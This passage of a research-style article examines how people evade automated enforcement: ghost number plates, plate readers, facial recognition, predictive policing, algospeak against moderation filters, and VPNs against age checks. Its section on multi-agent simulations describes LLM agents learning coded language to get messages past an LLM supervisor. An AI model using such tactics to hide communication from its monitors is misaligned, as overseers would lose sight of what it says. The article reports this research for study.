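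The meaning of the figure has also shifted. The parliamentary group wrote that about 1 in 15 plates "may be illegible" to the cameras. Lancefield (2025), reporting on the group's work for the *Independent*, wrote that up to one in 15 vehicles may use plates designed to evade them, but a plate can also be illegible because it is dirty or broken. A minister told Parliament that the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) "does not hold data" on how many illegal plates are in use (Parallel Parliament, *Vehicle Number Plates*, 2025), so the government can't settle the matter.

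Other figures are better documented but measure different things. GB News' *Drivers issued urgent 'ghost' number plate warning* reports that the ANPR system reads 97 per cent of plates correctly, so it misreads about one in 33. That figure includes misreads with innocent causes but may exclude plates that cameras fail to notice altogether. In London, authorities reject 10 to 15 per cent of traffic offences, around 13,000 a month, because the plate is unreadable. The share of unreadable plates among all cars is probably lower, because these cases include only vehicles caught on camera committing an offence, and drivers who plan to break the rules have the most reason to disguise their plates.

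### Cameras that look for disguised plates

Police began testing cameras that can detect ghost plates. In a two-week pilot in Birmingham in 2025, the cameras detected 4,335 uses of ghost plates by 2,961 vehicles, according to Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025). The report doesn't say how many vehicles passed the cameras, so these numbers can't be used to check the claim of one in 15. It also says many of the plates had raised "3D" or "4D" characters. The DVLA had told suppliers that raised characters were legal if the plate met the British Standard, so some of these drivers may have bought the plates for their looks, without meaning to evade cameras.

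The trials continued in 2026. Richman (2026), in *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law*, reports that police using a MAV Systems camera were finding between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day in some busy areas. Richman takes the length of the tests, nearly two years in some places, as a sign that the camera works, but it could equally mean that the police haven't decided.

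MAV's own publicity, in Mandel (2026), *ANPR camera manufacturer wins ‘Innovation of the Year’ at Made in Britain*, describes 628 suspected users of disguised plates in 14 days at one parking site, worth over £10,000 a month. That rate implies about 1,350 suspects a month, or roughly £7 each. This is closer to the price of parking than to a fine, which suggests that the operator expects to penalise only a small share of them.

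The same camera also compares a vehicle's make, model and colour with the registration record, because a cloned plate leads to the wrong owner even when it is read correctly. If ghost plates stop working, cloning is an obvious substitute. But cloning was already growing before the new cameras arrived. Reports of suspected clones rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026) by the BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing. So a continued rise after 2026 would not by itself show that drivers were switching from ghost plates to cloned ones.

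Police have also returned to checking number plates in person. Greater Manchester officers tried a handheld infrared device that let them fine drivers at the roadside, according to the College of Policing. In September 2026 the Department for Transport announced funding for a national policing centre that will test goggles for the same purpose (*Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*). The annual roadworthiness test also covers plates, but the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that many offenders fit a proper set for the test and change them afterwards (Westminster Brief, *Number Plates Intended to Defeat Enforcement Cameras*, 2026).

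Some drivers in Britain responded to cameras by using plates the cameras couldn't read, and authorities responded with cameras that detect those plates. Nobody has published detection rates from before and after the new cameras were introduced, so it isn't known how much they have reduced evasion, or whether plate makers have found a way round them.

### Fines in Britain, jail in Florida

The usual British penalty for an illegal plate is £100. In the same Lords exchange, Lord Snape suggested that a false plate was a better bet than insuring a vehicle properly. London's charge for high-polluting vehicles is £12.50 a day, so a driver who avoids it with an illegal plate on 250 days a year saves £3,125. If police stopped that driver once a year, even a £1,000 fine would leave the driver more than £2,000 ahead. More frequent checks would reduce that gain, as would taking away the car or the licence.

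| Measure | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, fixed penalty | £100, or up to £1,000 in court | In force |
| Britain, Sarah Coombes's bill | At least £1,000 and six penalty points | Proposed |
| Britain, government consultation | Penalty points and seizure of the vehicle | Consultation closed in March 2026 |
| Florida, altering a plate or owning a device that obscures one | Up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine | In force since October 2025 |
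| Florida, making or selling such a device | Up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine | In force since October 2025 |
| Florida, using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest | Up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine | In force since October 2025 |

The figures for Coombes's bill come from GB News' *Motorists face £1,000 fines and car insurance spikes for breaking driving rules*. The government's consultation questions are in *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences*, which says police and road safety groups had complained that offenders were hiding who owned or drove a car. Tougher penalties would therefore be a response to evasion, but by September 2026 ministers had announced only that they had consulted on them.

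Florida has already escalated with a law that covers anything that interferes with the "detectability" of a plate or the ability to record it, even if a person can read the plate easily. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* discusses a decal by the musician and engineer Benn Jordan that leaves the plate legible to people but not to AI readers. The right-to-repair campaigner Louis Rossmann objects that the state has made it a crime to challenge surveillance equipment even when nobody uses the tool to break another law. British law also requires plates to meet a standard. The main difference is that Florida can jail someone for owning the device, which deters researchers who test the readers as well as drivers who dodge tolls.

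### The revolt against plate-reader networks

British drivers with ghost plates usually want to avoid a charge, but many Americans who object to plate readers have broken no rule and don't want the police to have a record of where they go. Flock Safety, which leads the American market, says its cameras read plates about 20 billion times a month in more than 6,000 communities, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Read 20 Billion License Plates A Month*. The cameras also record a car's make, colour and distinguishing marks such as bumper stickers. Police can search the records, get an alert when a particular car passes and sometimes trace where it has been.

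Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the company played a role in about a million arrests last year. That would be about one in seven of the roughly seven million arrests American police make each year. "Played a role" could mean anything from solving a murder to confirming an address the police already had, and the figure doesn't show how many of those arrests would have happened anyway. Local officials give more specific examples, including homicides, robberies and missing people. Even if all million arrests depended on the cameras, they would have made about 240,000 plate reads for each arrest.

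When a city installs plate readers to find stolen cars, other agencies may use them for other purposes. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration officers, and that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The office said it was worried about her safety. Individual officers have also abused the system. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used it more than 200 times to track a former girlfriend and her new partner.

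Plate readers can also produce more alerts than police can handle. Oakland's police switched off stolen-car alerts because there were so many, an example of the congestion in Jin and colleagues' model.

Some cities have ended their contracts for plate-reading cameras. Austin let its contract lapse in 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its own that summer after a state audit found that federal border officers had been able to see Illinois data. By February 2026, Carscoops was reporting on why cities were "pulling the plug". Other cities have kept the cameras despite protests. In Troy, New York, residents criticised the city's leaders at a council meeting that ran past midnight. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that police should use the technology only for the worst crimes.

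Opponents also act outside council meetings. The website DeFlock maps the cameras, another site lets people search for their own plates, and vandals have attacked cameras with paint, stickers and saws. A driver who hides a plate to avoid a toll gets a private benefit and wants nobody to notice, while a resident who speaks at a council meeting wants publicity, gives their name and, if the campaign succeeds, gets the camera removed for everybody. Campaigners can use a map of cameras to support their case, and offenders can use it to choose a route. Someone who takes a longer route to avoid cameras on a lawful trip is not evading enforcement.

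Vandals break the law for political reasons, which makes it easier for an authority to treat all opposition as a policing problem. They also can't achieve much against a network of this size unless they persuade other people, whereas a council vote can close the whole local system.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is harder to avoid than plate readers, which people can avoid by not driving. Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems scan a crowd and compare every face with a watchlist of wanted people. Retrospective systems take a single picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, and search a database for similar faces. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of vans with live systems from 10 to 50.

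The error rate depends heavily on whether false alerts are divided by faces scanned or by total alerts. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces, received 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, which is about 3 per million faces or 1 in 200 alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias, especially without knowing the racial mix of the people scanned, but they are a good reason to keep checking for one.

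Britain's retrospective system shows a much clearer bias. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested how often the system returned a candidate when the person searched for was not in the police database. At one setting this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. For black women it was 9.9 per cent. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the required similarity to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

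A facial recognition match is only a lead, and an officer is supposed to check it. But Angela Lipps spent months in jail after a mistaken match. An officer who receives one plausible face may look for evidence that confirms it. A stricter match setting makes police miss some real leads, while a looser one puts more innocent people at risk, disproportionately those who are black or Asian.

There is less evidence on how people change their behaviour. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, 38 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition, though many may have gone anyway. Covering one's face is the simplest response, but it attracts attention. During a 2019 trial in Romford, east London, a man who wasn't hiding any crime pulled his jumper over his face to avoid being scanned as he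 passed the cameras. Officers stopped him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

### Predictive policing and its feedback loop

A camera records what happens in front of it, while predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen next or who will commit it. Police send patrols based on those estimates. The patrols then record crimes in the places they visit, and the software uses those records in its next predictions.

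Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have 60 past offences on file in district A and 40 in district B. If they divide ten weekly patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and four to B. If each patrol records five offences, the totals after a week are 90 and 60, so A still gets six patrols out of ten. The imbalance never corrects itself, although both districts have the same amount of dealing. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, A's total rises to 110 after one week and 160 after two, while B's stays at 40. Software using these records would then attribute 80 per cent of the crime to A.

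In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed mathematically that if one district has even slightly more crime than the other, dividing patrols in proportion to the records eventually sends nearly all of them there. To correct this, they proposed giving less weight to offences found where the police were already likely to patrol. In the example, dividing the offences by the number of patrols gives five per patrol in both districts.

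Lum and Isaac had made the problem widely known with *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They took drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California, and ran them through a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial product. They also used a national health survey to estimate that drug users lived across most of the city. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in a few poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods, and black residents would have been in its target areas at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols raised recorded crime in those areas by 20 per cent, the algorithm's predictions became even more concentrated.

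This was a simulation. Drug offences suit its argument because police find most of them by looking. Victims report burglaries and car thefts wherever the patrols are, so the feedback loop is weaker for those crimes. PredPol's founders said they left out drug offences for this reason. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. Their experiment compared the software with existing police practice, which may itself have been biased.

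The software's accuracy has also disappointed. The Markup, a news site, compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there in 2018, and fewer than half a per cent matched. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Predictive policing has continued without it. SoundThinking, an American company best known for gunshot sensors, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology and sells a tool for directing patrols. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 British police forces had used systems that predict where crime will occur. The British government also plans to have a national crime map by 2030 that would use AI to predict offences.

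Little research has measured how residents respond when police use an algorithm to decide where to patrol. There is more direct evidence about people whom police single out by name. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, made a list of likely offenders from criminal records and other data, and deputies repeatedly visited them and their relatives, sometimes fining families for uncut grass. One father, Robert Jones, eventually moved his family out of the county, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who saw only the county's records. In 2024 the office admitted in a settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

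### People who avoid being on record

Jones's family left the area, but other people stay and avoid institutions that keep records. The sociologist Sarah Brayne called this "system avoidance" in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014). She used two national surveys that followed young Americans into adulthood, with 15,170 and 8,894 respondents. People who had been stopped by police, arrested or jailed were less likely than others to get medical care when they needed it, have a bank account, or be in work or education. Their odds of going without needed medical care were roughly 30 per cent higher, after she allowed for differences in background and behaviour.

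People who have been in trouble with the police may also be poorer or less organised, or employers may turn them away. Brayne therefore also looked at volunteering and religious attendance, which involve institutions that don't usually keep formal records about people. People with police contact were no less likely to take part in these. A general withdrawal from society would have reduced these activities too, so this comparison is her best evidence that people are avoiding records. It doesn't rule out poverty or rejection by employers, since churches don't charge for admission or check criminal records. Fear of records probably explains the avoidance of hospitals and banks better than it explains unemployment.

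Immigration enforcement provides a stronger test, because the authorities do search such records. Under the Secure Communities programme, which began in 2008, local jails' fingerprint checks also went automatically to the immigration authorities. The programme reached counties at different times, which let Alsan and Yang, in *Fear and the Safety Net*, compare households before and after it arrived. Hispanic families headed by American citizens became less likely to claim food assistance or sign up for subsidised health insurance. The citizens themselves couldn't be deported, but many had relatives or friends who could.

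Authorities have since linked many more databases. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that immigration officers would gain access to the personal details of 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Agents also began using a phone app that identifies people from a picture of their face. Patients cannot withdraw an address they gave a clinic years ago, so their main remaining choice is whether to go back to the clinic.

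School attendance reflects some of the response. Thomas Dee, an economist at Stanford University, examined attendance in five districts in California's Central Valley after immigration raids in January 2025. Daily absences in January and February were about 22 per cent higher than expected from earlier years, and the increase was largest among the youngest children. In January 2026, during a much larger operation in Minneapolis, the city's schools offered remote lessons to families who were afraid to leave home.

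These parents may have feared the journey to school more than the school register, so attendance figures don't isolate the effect of record-keeping. The agents are unlikely to be looking for a small child who misses lessons. If the family also stops visiting the doctor, the child misses a check-up and the authorities no longer have an up-to-date address.

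## How do people get around automated moderation, censorship and age checks?

Online platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they rely heavily on software to find the ones that break their rules. Some users respond by replacing words they think the software looks for. On TikTok, for example, many people write "unalive" instead of "kill". Researchers call this coded language algospeak. Unlike a secret code, it is meant to be clear to as many people as possible and unclear only to the software.

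People who sell drugs or spread abuse disguise their posts to get past filters, and so do people who fear that a filter will wrongly remove a post about suicide prevention or their own sexuality. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same methods serve both groups. Someone who disguises a post that breaks no rule is trying to avoid a false positive, not to evade enforcement.

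### How much disguise is too much?

A word disguised well enough to pass a filter may also confuse its intended readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19 and produced 700 messages by disguising up to five of the most telling words in each statement. Their seven methods included respellings, emoji, paraphrases and code words.

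They then gave the messages to seven language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model had to decide whether a message contained misinformation and, in a separate test, reconstruct the original words as a stand-in for a human reader.

Let *d* be the number of disguised words. Fillies and colleagues describe the share of readers who still understand the message as

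*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*α*(*d* − *β*))),

where *β* is the point at which half of them lose the meaning and *α* is how steeply understanding falls around it. A similar curve, *D*(*d*), gives the chance that the moderator detects the violation. Someone who wants a message to be both read and left alone looks for the *d* that makes *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)) as large as possible.

When code words replaced ordinary ones, GPT-4o-mini lost the meaning at about 0.85 replaced words but didn't miss half of the violations until about 2.7. The table's estimates of how often a message would succeed are calculated from the model's two fitted curves.

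| Code words in the message | Chance of passing the moderator | Chance that the reader understands | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 | 7% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

The curve slightly underestimates how well readers recover the meaning, since the model reconstructed 40 per cent of single code words. However, the paper's appendix puts the detection threshold at 3.7 words instead of 2.7, which would make it even harder to get past the moderator. With code words, all seven models lost the meaning before they stopped detecting the violation.

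Familiar respellings, such as a number in place of a letter, fooled few of the models even when five words had changed. With one kind of respelling, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast missed most of the false statements once three or four words had changed, but could still reconstruct the words when five had changed, a gap that evaders could use. Detection fell significantly with more disguise in 42 of the 49 pairings of model and method, and reconstruction did so in 33.

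People might do better than these models, because they can get the gist of a sentence without recovering every word. They may also already know the code. If every reader knew it, a message with two code words would succeed 26 per cent of the time instead of almost never. A closed group can therefore disguise its messages heavily, but newcomers won't understand them. Chilean fish vendors had a similar problem when they hid their hake and lost customers. If a code becomes popular enough for newcomers to understand, moderators can learn it too.

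### Can newer models find the codes?

Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. When the prompt described 11 ways of hiding meaning, the models correctly identified whether a post contained coded language 83 to 84 per cent of the time. On 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, accuracy ranged from 63 to 81 per cent. About 15 per cent of the coded expressions in the English posts combined several methods, so a detector that recognises each method separately can still encounter new combinations.

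About 45 per cent of the English posts contained coded language because the researchers had looked for posts likely to contain it. On a real platform the share would probably be much lower, so a larger proportion of flags would be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are coded and the detector misclassifies 16 per cent of both coded and ordinary posts. It finds 84 coded posts but also flags 1,584 ordinary ones, so about 19 in 20 flags are wrong. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the writer meant harm. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors for early screening, not automatic removal.

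### Harmful videos on Douyin and Kwai

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of how often people who post harmful material disguise it. The researchers set up accounts that imitated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video platforms. In the second half of 2025, the platforms recommended 168,165 videos to these accounts, about 6 per cent of which were potentially harmful to teenagers. More than half of the potentially harmful videos sexualised minors, and others promoted dangerous stunts or smoking.

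The researchers also examined 1,755 harmful videos by hand. In 11 per cent, the creator had disguised the wording, for example by giving self-harm a cheerful name, and in 23 per cent had added distractions such as irrelevant slogans, emoji or visual effects. These are percentages of the harmful videos the team had searched for, not of everything on the platforms.

At least about two-thirds of the videos used neither tactic. Their creators may have had little need to hide. On Kwai, 96 per cent of the harmful videos found in December 2025 were still available a month later, as were 83 per cent on Douyin. Zhou and colleagues report that disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to survive the first month, but so few videos were removed overall that disguise can explain only part of why harmful videos stayed online.

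A government crackdown in September 2025 made a larger difference. For two accounts the team followed throughout, the share of harmful videos fell from 14.6 and 12.9 per cent in July to about 3 per cent in October, and was still below 4 per cent in December. Most of the harmful videos found in October stayed online for at least three months, so the platforms may have cut exposure more by changing recommendations than by deleting videos. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the platforms could have contributed.

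Both apps also have a "Youth Mode". In the team's tests, none of the 8,551 videos it showed was harmful. But teenagers could leave the filter off, so they had no reason to learn to get around it. Only 41.5 per cent of the 12- and 13-year-olds in the team's survey used it, and 30.6 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. Most of the others said they didn't need it, and many found it dull.

### Agents that learn to talk past a supervisor

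Researchers have also used language models to simulate how coded speech develops. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents discuss forbidden subjects under a GPT-3.5 supervisor. The supervisor checked each message for banned keywords, then assessed its meaning. It explained each violation it found, and the agents used a log of these failures to revise their approach before the next round.

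The agents had to tell each other a number, arrange an illegal pet sale or debate the release of treated water from a nuclear plant. In the number game, an agent with the number 58 mentioned a perfectly balanced seesaw to suggest a number near the middle of the range. GPT-4 learned faster than GPT-3.5. By round 7, its conversations lasted as long as GPT-3.5's did in round 17.

The 2025 version, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared four newer models under a GPT-4o-mini supervisor. Each agent had two sets of strategies, one for avoiding detection and one for being understood. A genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection, favoured the strategies that had worked, combined some of them and added new ones based on recent failures. The team ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each model in a password game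 and a pet sale.

The agents generally got better at both avoiding detection and passing on information, but the supervisor still cut off many conversations. Each conversation could last up to five turns, so 50 rounds allowed 250 turns. GPT-4o completed the most, with about 136 in the pet sale and 84 in the password game. The other three models completed between 50 and 76.

Forty people then rated a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations. Average scores were at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how well the raters understood the hidden message. If the raters could work out what the agents meant, a more capable supervisor probably could too.

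These experiments show that language models told to evade a supervisor can learn from its explanations. They don't show an arms race, because the supervisor never learned anything. They also offer little evidence about how human slang develops. The agents mostly used metaphors and rarely invented true code words, and in the 2025 version they talked only in pairs, so no expression could spread through a community or go out of fashion. Real users may also give up after losing an account, which these agents couldn't do.

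### Russia's contest over VPNs

When a government blocks a whole website, coded language doesn't help, so people use circumvention software, most often a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the local internet provider can't see which site the user is visiting, and the user appears to the site to be at the server's location.

Russia began keeping a national register of blocked websites in 2012. People used VPNs to reach them, so a 2017 law required VPN services to block the same sites, but most foreign providers refused. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which kept moving to new internet addresses. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses, disrupting many unrelated services, before giving up in 2020.

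A 2019 Russian law required internet providers to install state-controlled equipment that can recognise types of traffic, including many VPN connections. Developers responded by making VPN traffic look like ordinary web browsing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, demand for VPNs briefly rose to more than 20 times its earlier level, according to the review site Top10VPN.

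In March 2024, the government banned the promotion of ways around the blocks. That summer, Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. Since September 2025, people have risked fines for advertising VPNs and for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist works. Using a VPN to commit a crime can also lead to a harsher sentence.

By early 2026 Roskomnadzor had restricted more than 400 VPN services, and in February Russia blocked WhatsApp while promoting a state-backed messenger called Max. Using a VPN was still not an offence in itself, so ordinary users faced slower and less reliable connections more than punishment. These moves look like escalation by the government, but the number of blocked services doesn't show how many people have lost access, since users can switch to another.

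### Britain's age checks

Britain introduced a milder barrier on 25 July 2025, when it began requiring sites that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks, such as a face scan or an identity document. Users completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of that year, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

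VPN use jumped as soon as the rules took effect. Lancefield reports Ofcom's estimates that daily users rose from about 650,000 beforehand to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November. About two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within roughly three months. The remaining rise of about 250,000 users is substantial and lasting, but much smaller than the August increase.

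Pornhub's unique visitors fell by 31 per cent between July and August. Some people probably stopped visiting, but others may have used a VPN to appear to be abroad, or switched to sites without age checks. Switching sites, known as displacement, requires no technical skill. Ofcom found that some sites without checks had gained visitors, and that almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks.

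### How many children used VPNs?

Ofcom's daily figures count users of VPN apps but don't show their ages. Childnet's *Young people’s use of VPNs* (2025) concluded from November surveys that children hadn't caused the July surge in VPN use. Other surveys give different figures for how common VPNs are among children, partly because their questions cover different periods.

| Survey | Children who had used a VPN | Children who had used one to reach age-restricted material |
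|---|---|---|
| BMG Research, for the government | 26% ever | 7% |
| YouGov, for the VPN Trust Initiative | 14% in the past year | About 1% |
| Internet Matters | 8% in the past year | About 1% |

The government's figures come from BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Its figure of 7 per cent looks slightly high, because 26 per cent of children used VPNs and 22 per cent of those gave this reason, which comes to about 6 per cent of all children. The VPN Trust Initiative (2026) represents companies that would lose from restrictions, but Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, found similarly low use for adult content. All three relied on children to admit what they did, and BMG first contacted most of them through their parents.

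The Gambling Commission tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment, described in *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?*. One group of children saw four activities and said how many, but not which, they thought their peers had done. Another group saw the same four plus using a VPN to gamble. The averages were 2.1 and 2.23, so the Commission estimated that 13 per cent of children believed their peers had used a VPN to gamble. This figure measures children's beliefs about their peers, not how many children gamble this way. The survey had 1,020 children, and if their answers typically varied by about one item, the margin of error would be nearly as large as the estimate.

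VPNs weren't the main way around age checks. In BMG's survey, 39 per cent of children said they had got past a check at least once, but only 10 per cent had done so by changing their apparent location. Many more had pretended to be older, usually by giving a false date of birth. Over half had chosen a site or app because it had no check or an easy one. Most of the reported evasion therefore involved the weak checks that the new rules were meant to replace.

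The survey can't establish whether the rules led children to take up VPNs. More than half of the children who used VPNs had started within the previous year, but every year some children reach the age at which they first try them. Ekaterina Hertog of the Oxford Internet Institute noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online* that the study is descriptive and cannot show cause and effect.

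### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it began requiring ten large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Only the companies can be fined, up to A$49.5 million, and not children or their parents. By mid-January, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only roughly 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts. The total also doesn't show how many children stopped using social media.

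Some teenagers kept their accounts because a face scan overestimated their age. Others downloaded apps that the ban didn't cover, but the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, said in January that downloads had spiked without a matching spike in use. A VPN is less useful for getting around the ban than for visiting a pornography site that doesn't require a login. It changes a user's apparent location, but an existing account may still reveal the user's age and country through friends, phone number or past activity.

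### What British regulators did next

In August 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called VPNs "a loophole that needs closing" and asked for age checks on them, according to the BBC's *Stop children using VPNs to watch porn, ministers told*. Such checks would have been a clear escalation. The government considered limits on VPNs but rejected them in July 2026, when it published the BMG survey. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited the "legitimate privacy and security uses" of VPNs. Privacy was also the reason child users gave most often in the survey, and 43 per cent of them said a parent paid for the service.

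In June, British ministers announced a ban on certain social media for under-16s, which they expect to take effect in spring 2027. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* quotes the plan as requiring platforms to "take robust steps to detect and prevent" evasion by underage users.

Platforms struggle to tell whether a connection through a foreign VPN server comes from a British 14-year-old, a British adult who values privacy or someone who lives abroad. The simplest solution for a platform that fears a fine is to demand proof of age from all of them, but many adults who use a VPN for privacy would then have to submit a face scan or an identity document.

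## Does automation make punishment harsher?

A system that catches most violations can deter people with small penalties. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch 2 per cent of speeding trips, so the expected penalty is $4 per trip. If a camera raises the detection rate to 80 per cent and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty rises to $160. To keep it at $4, the authority would have to cut the fine to $5.

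If the authority leaves the fine unchanged, someone who speeds on 100 trips can expect to pay $16,000 instead of $400. Most drivers would slow down long before that, but those who didn't notice the camera would face a punishment forty times as heavy, even though nobody had voted to increase it.

Cutting the fine to $5 may go too far, because the old expected penalty may have deterred too few people and $5 might not cover the cost of sending the notice. Still, the argument implies that the fine can usually be reduced somewhat.

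Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, reach a similar conclusion for institutions that check what people tell them. In an example adapted from theirs, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can get it by inventing assets at a cost of 0.2 or by earning a real qualification at a cost of 0.6. To make honesty the better choice, the risk of being caught has to add at least 0.4 to the cost of lying. If the lender catches 20 per cent of lies, a liar who is caught has to end up 2 worse off than one who succeeds, which means losing the loan and paying a penalty of 1. If the lender catches 40 per cent, refusing the loan is enough.

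In the model, an enforcer that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers mild penalties and more detection. The speeding example illustrates a possible reason. If wrong accusations rise in proportion to detection, the $5 fine falls on forty times as many innocent people as the $200 fine, but each loses one-fortieth as much. Most people can absorb a wrongful $5 fine, but a wrongful $200 fine may leave someone unable to pay rent.

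Field evidence also casts doubt on large fines. Goldenbeld's *Increasing traffic fines* summarises a 2016 meta-analysis in which increases of up to 50 per cent had no effect on violations and increases of 50 to 100 per cent were associated with a 15 per cent fall. A review by the Department of Justice Canada found that higher fines can backfire when people consider them unfair. These results concern increases, so they don't show what would happen if an authority cut fines while catching far more people.

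### Did authorities lower the fines?

France reduced some speeding penalties after it introduced automatic cameras. It began installing them in late 2003, and about a year later it roughly halved the standard fine for slightly exceeding the speed limit outside towns, to €68. Since January 2024 it has also stopped taking a licence point from drivers who exceed the limit by less than 5 km/h.

New York City's speed cameras issue a $50 ticket with no licence points, while a police ticket for the same speed costs at least $90 and adds points. The camera fine is lower mainly because the camera identifies the car and not the driver, so the law treats the violation much like illegal parking. Nobody set the $50 according to the chance of being caught. A driver who speeds past a camera every day still faces a much higher expected penalty than one who occasionally speeds past a police officer.

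Other places kept their fines or raised them. Queensland increased its fine for using a phone while driving to A$1,000 in early 2020, before its detection cameras began issuing fines in late 2021, and has since raised it further. In October 2025 Maryland replaced its flat $40 speed-camera fine with a scale that reaches $425 for driving at least 40 miles an hour over the limit. Drivers just over the camera's threshold still pay $40, so the change is harsh only for the fastest drivers.

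Nobody seems to have compared penalties before and after automation across many places. These examples show that authorities can lower penalties, but not how often they do.

### What keeps penalties high

Lawmakers set many penalties when few offenders got caught, so each fine had to make up for the violations that went unpunished. Automation catches more offenders, which removes that reason for high fines, but the fines stay the same until lawmakers reduce them. A politician who proposes a reduction may look soft on offenders.

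Revenue from fines gives governments another reason not to change penalties. Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?* (2024) reports on a study that criticised cities for relying on camera fines. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American advocacy group, urges governments in its report *Caution* (2023) to spend this revenue only on one-time expenses, so that their regular budgets don't come to depend on people breaking the law. It also objects to the fees and interest that authorities add to unpaid fines.

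Fines can also pile up before a person learns of the first one. Suppose a driver speeds past a new camera twice every working day, and the first notice takes two weeks to arrive. By then the driver has passed the camera 20 times and, if it detects 80 per cent of offences, owes 16 fines. They total $3,200 at $200 each, or $80 at $5 each. A police officer who stopped the driver on the first day would have warned them on the spot.

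A traffic fine can quickly worsen a poor person's finances. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes how someone who can't pay a $175 ticket on time could owe thousands of dollars within months. It also reports that the economist Steven Mello linked Florida traffic tickets to credit and payroll records. He found that poor drivers became one percentage point less likely to have any earnings from a payroll job in the year after a traffic stop. Police officers issued those tickets, but a camera can issue many more.

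Evasion gives lawmakers a reason to create new offences, as Florida did for devices that hide number plates. Automation can also shift the burden of proof to the accused, because sending an automated accusation costs almost nothing, while the recipient may need days to disprove it.

### When most flags are wrong

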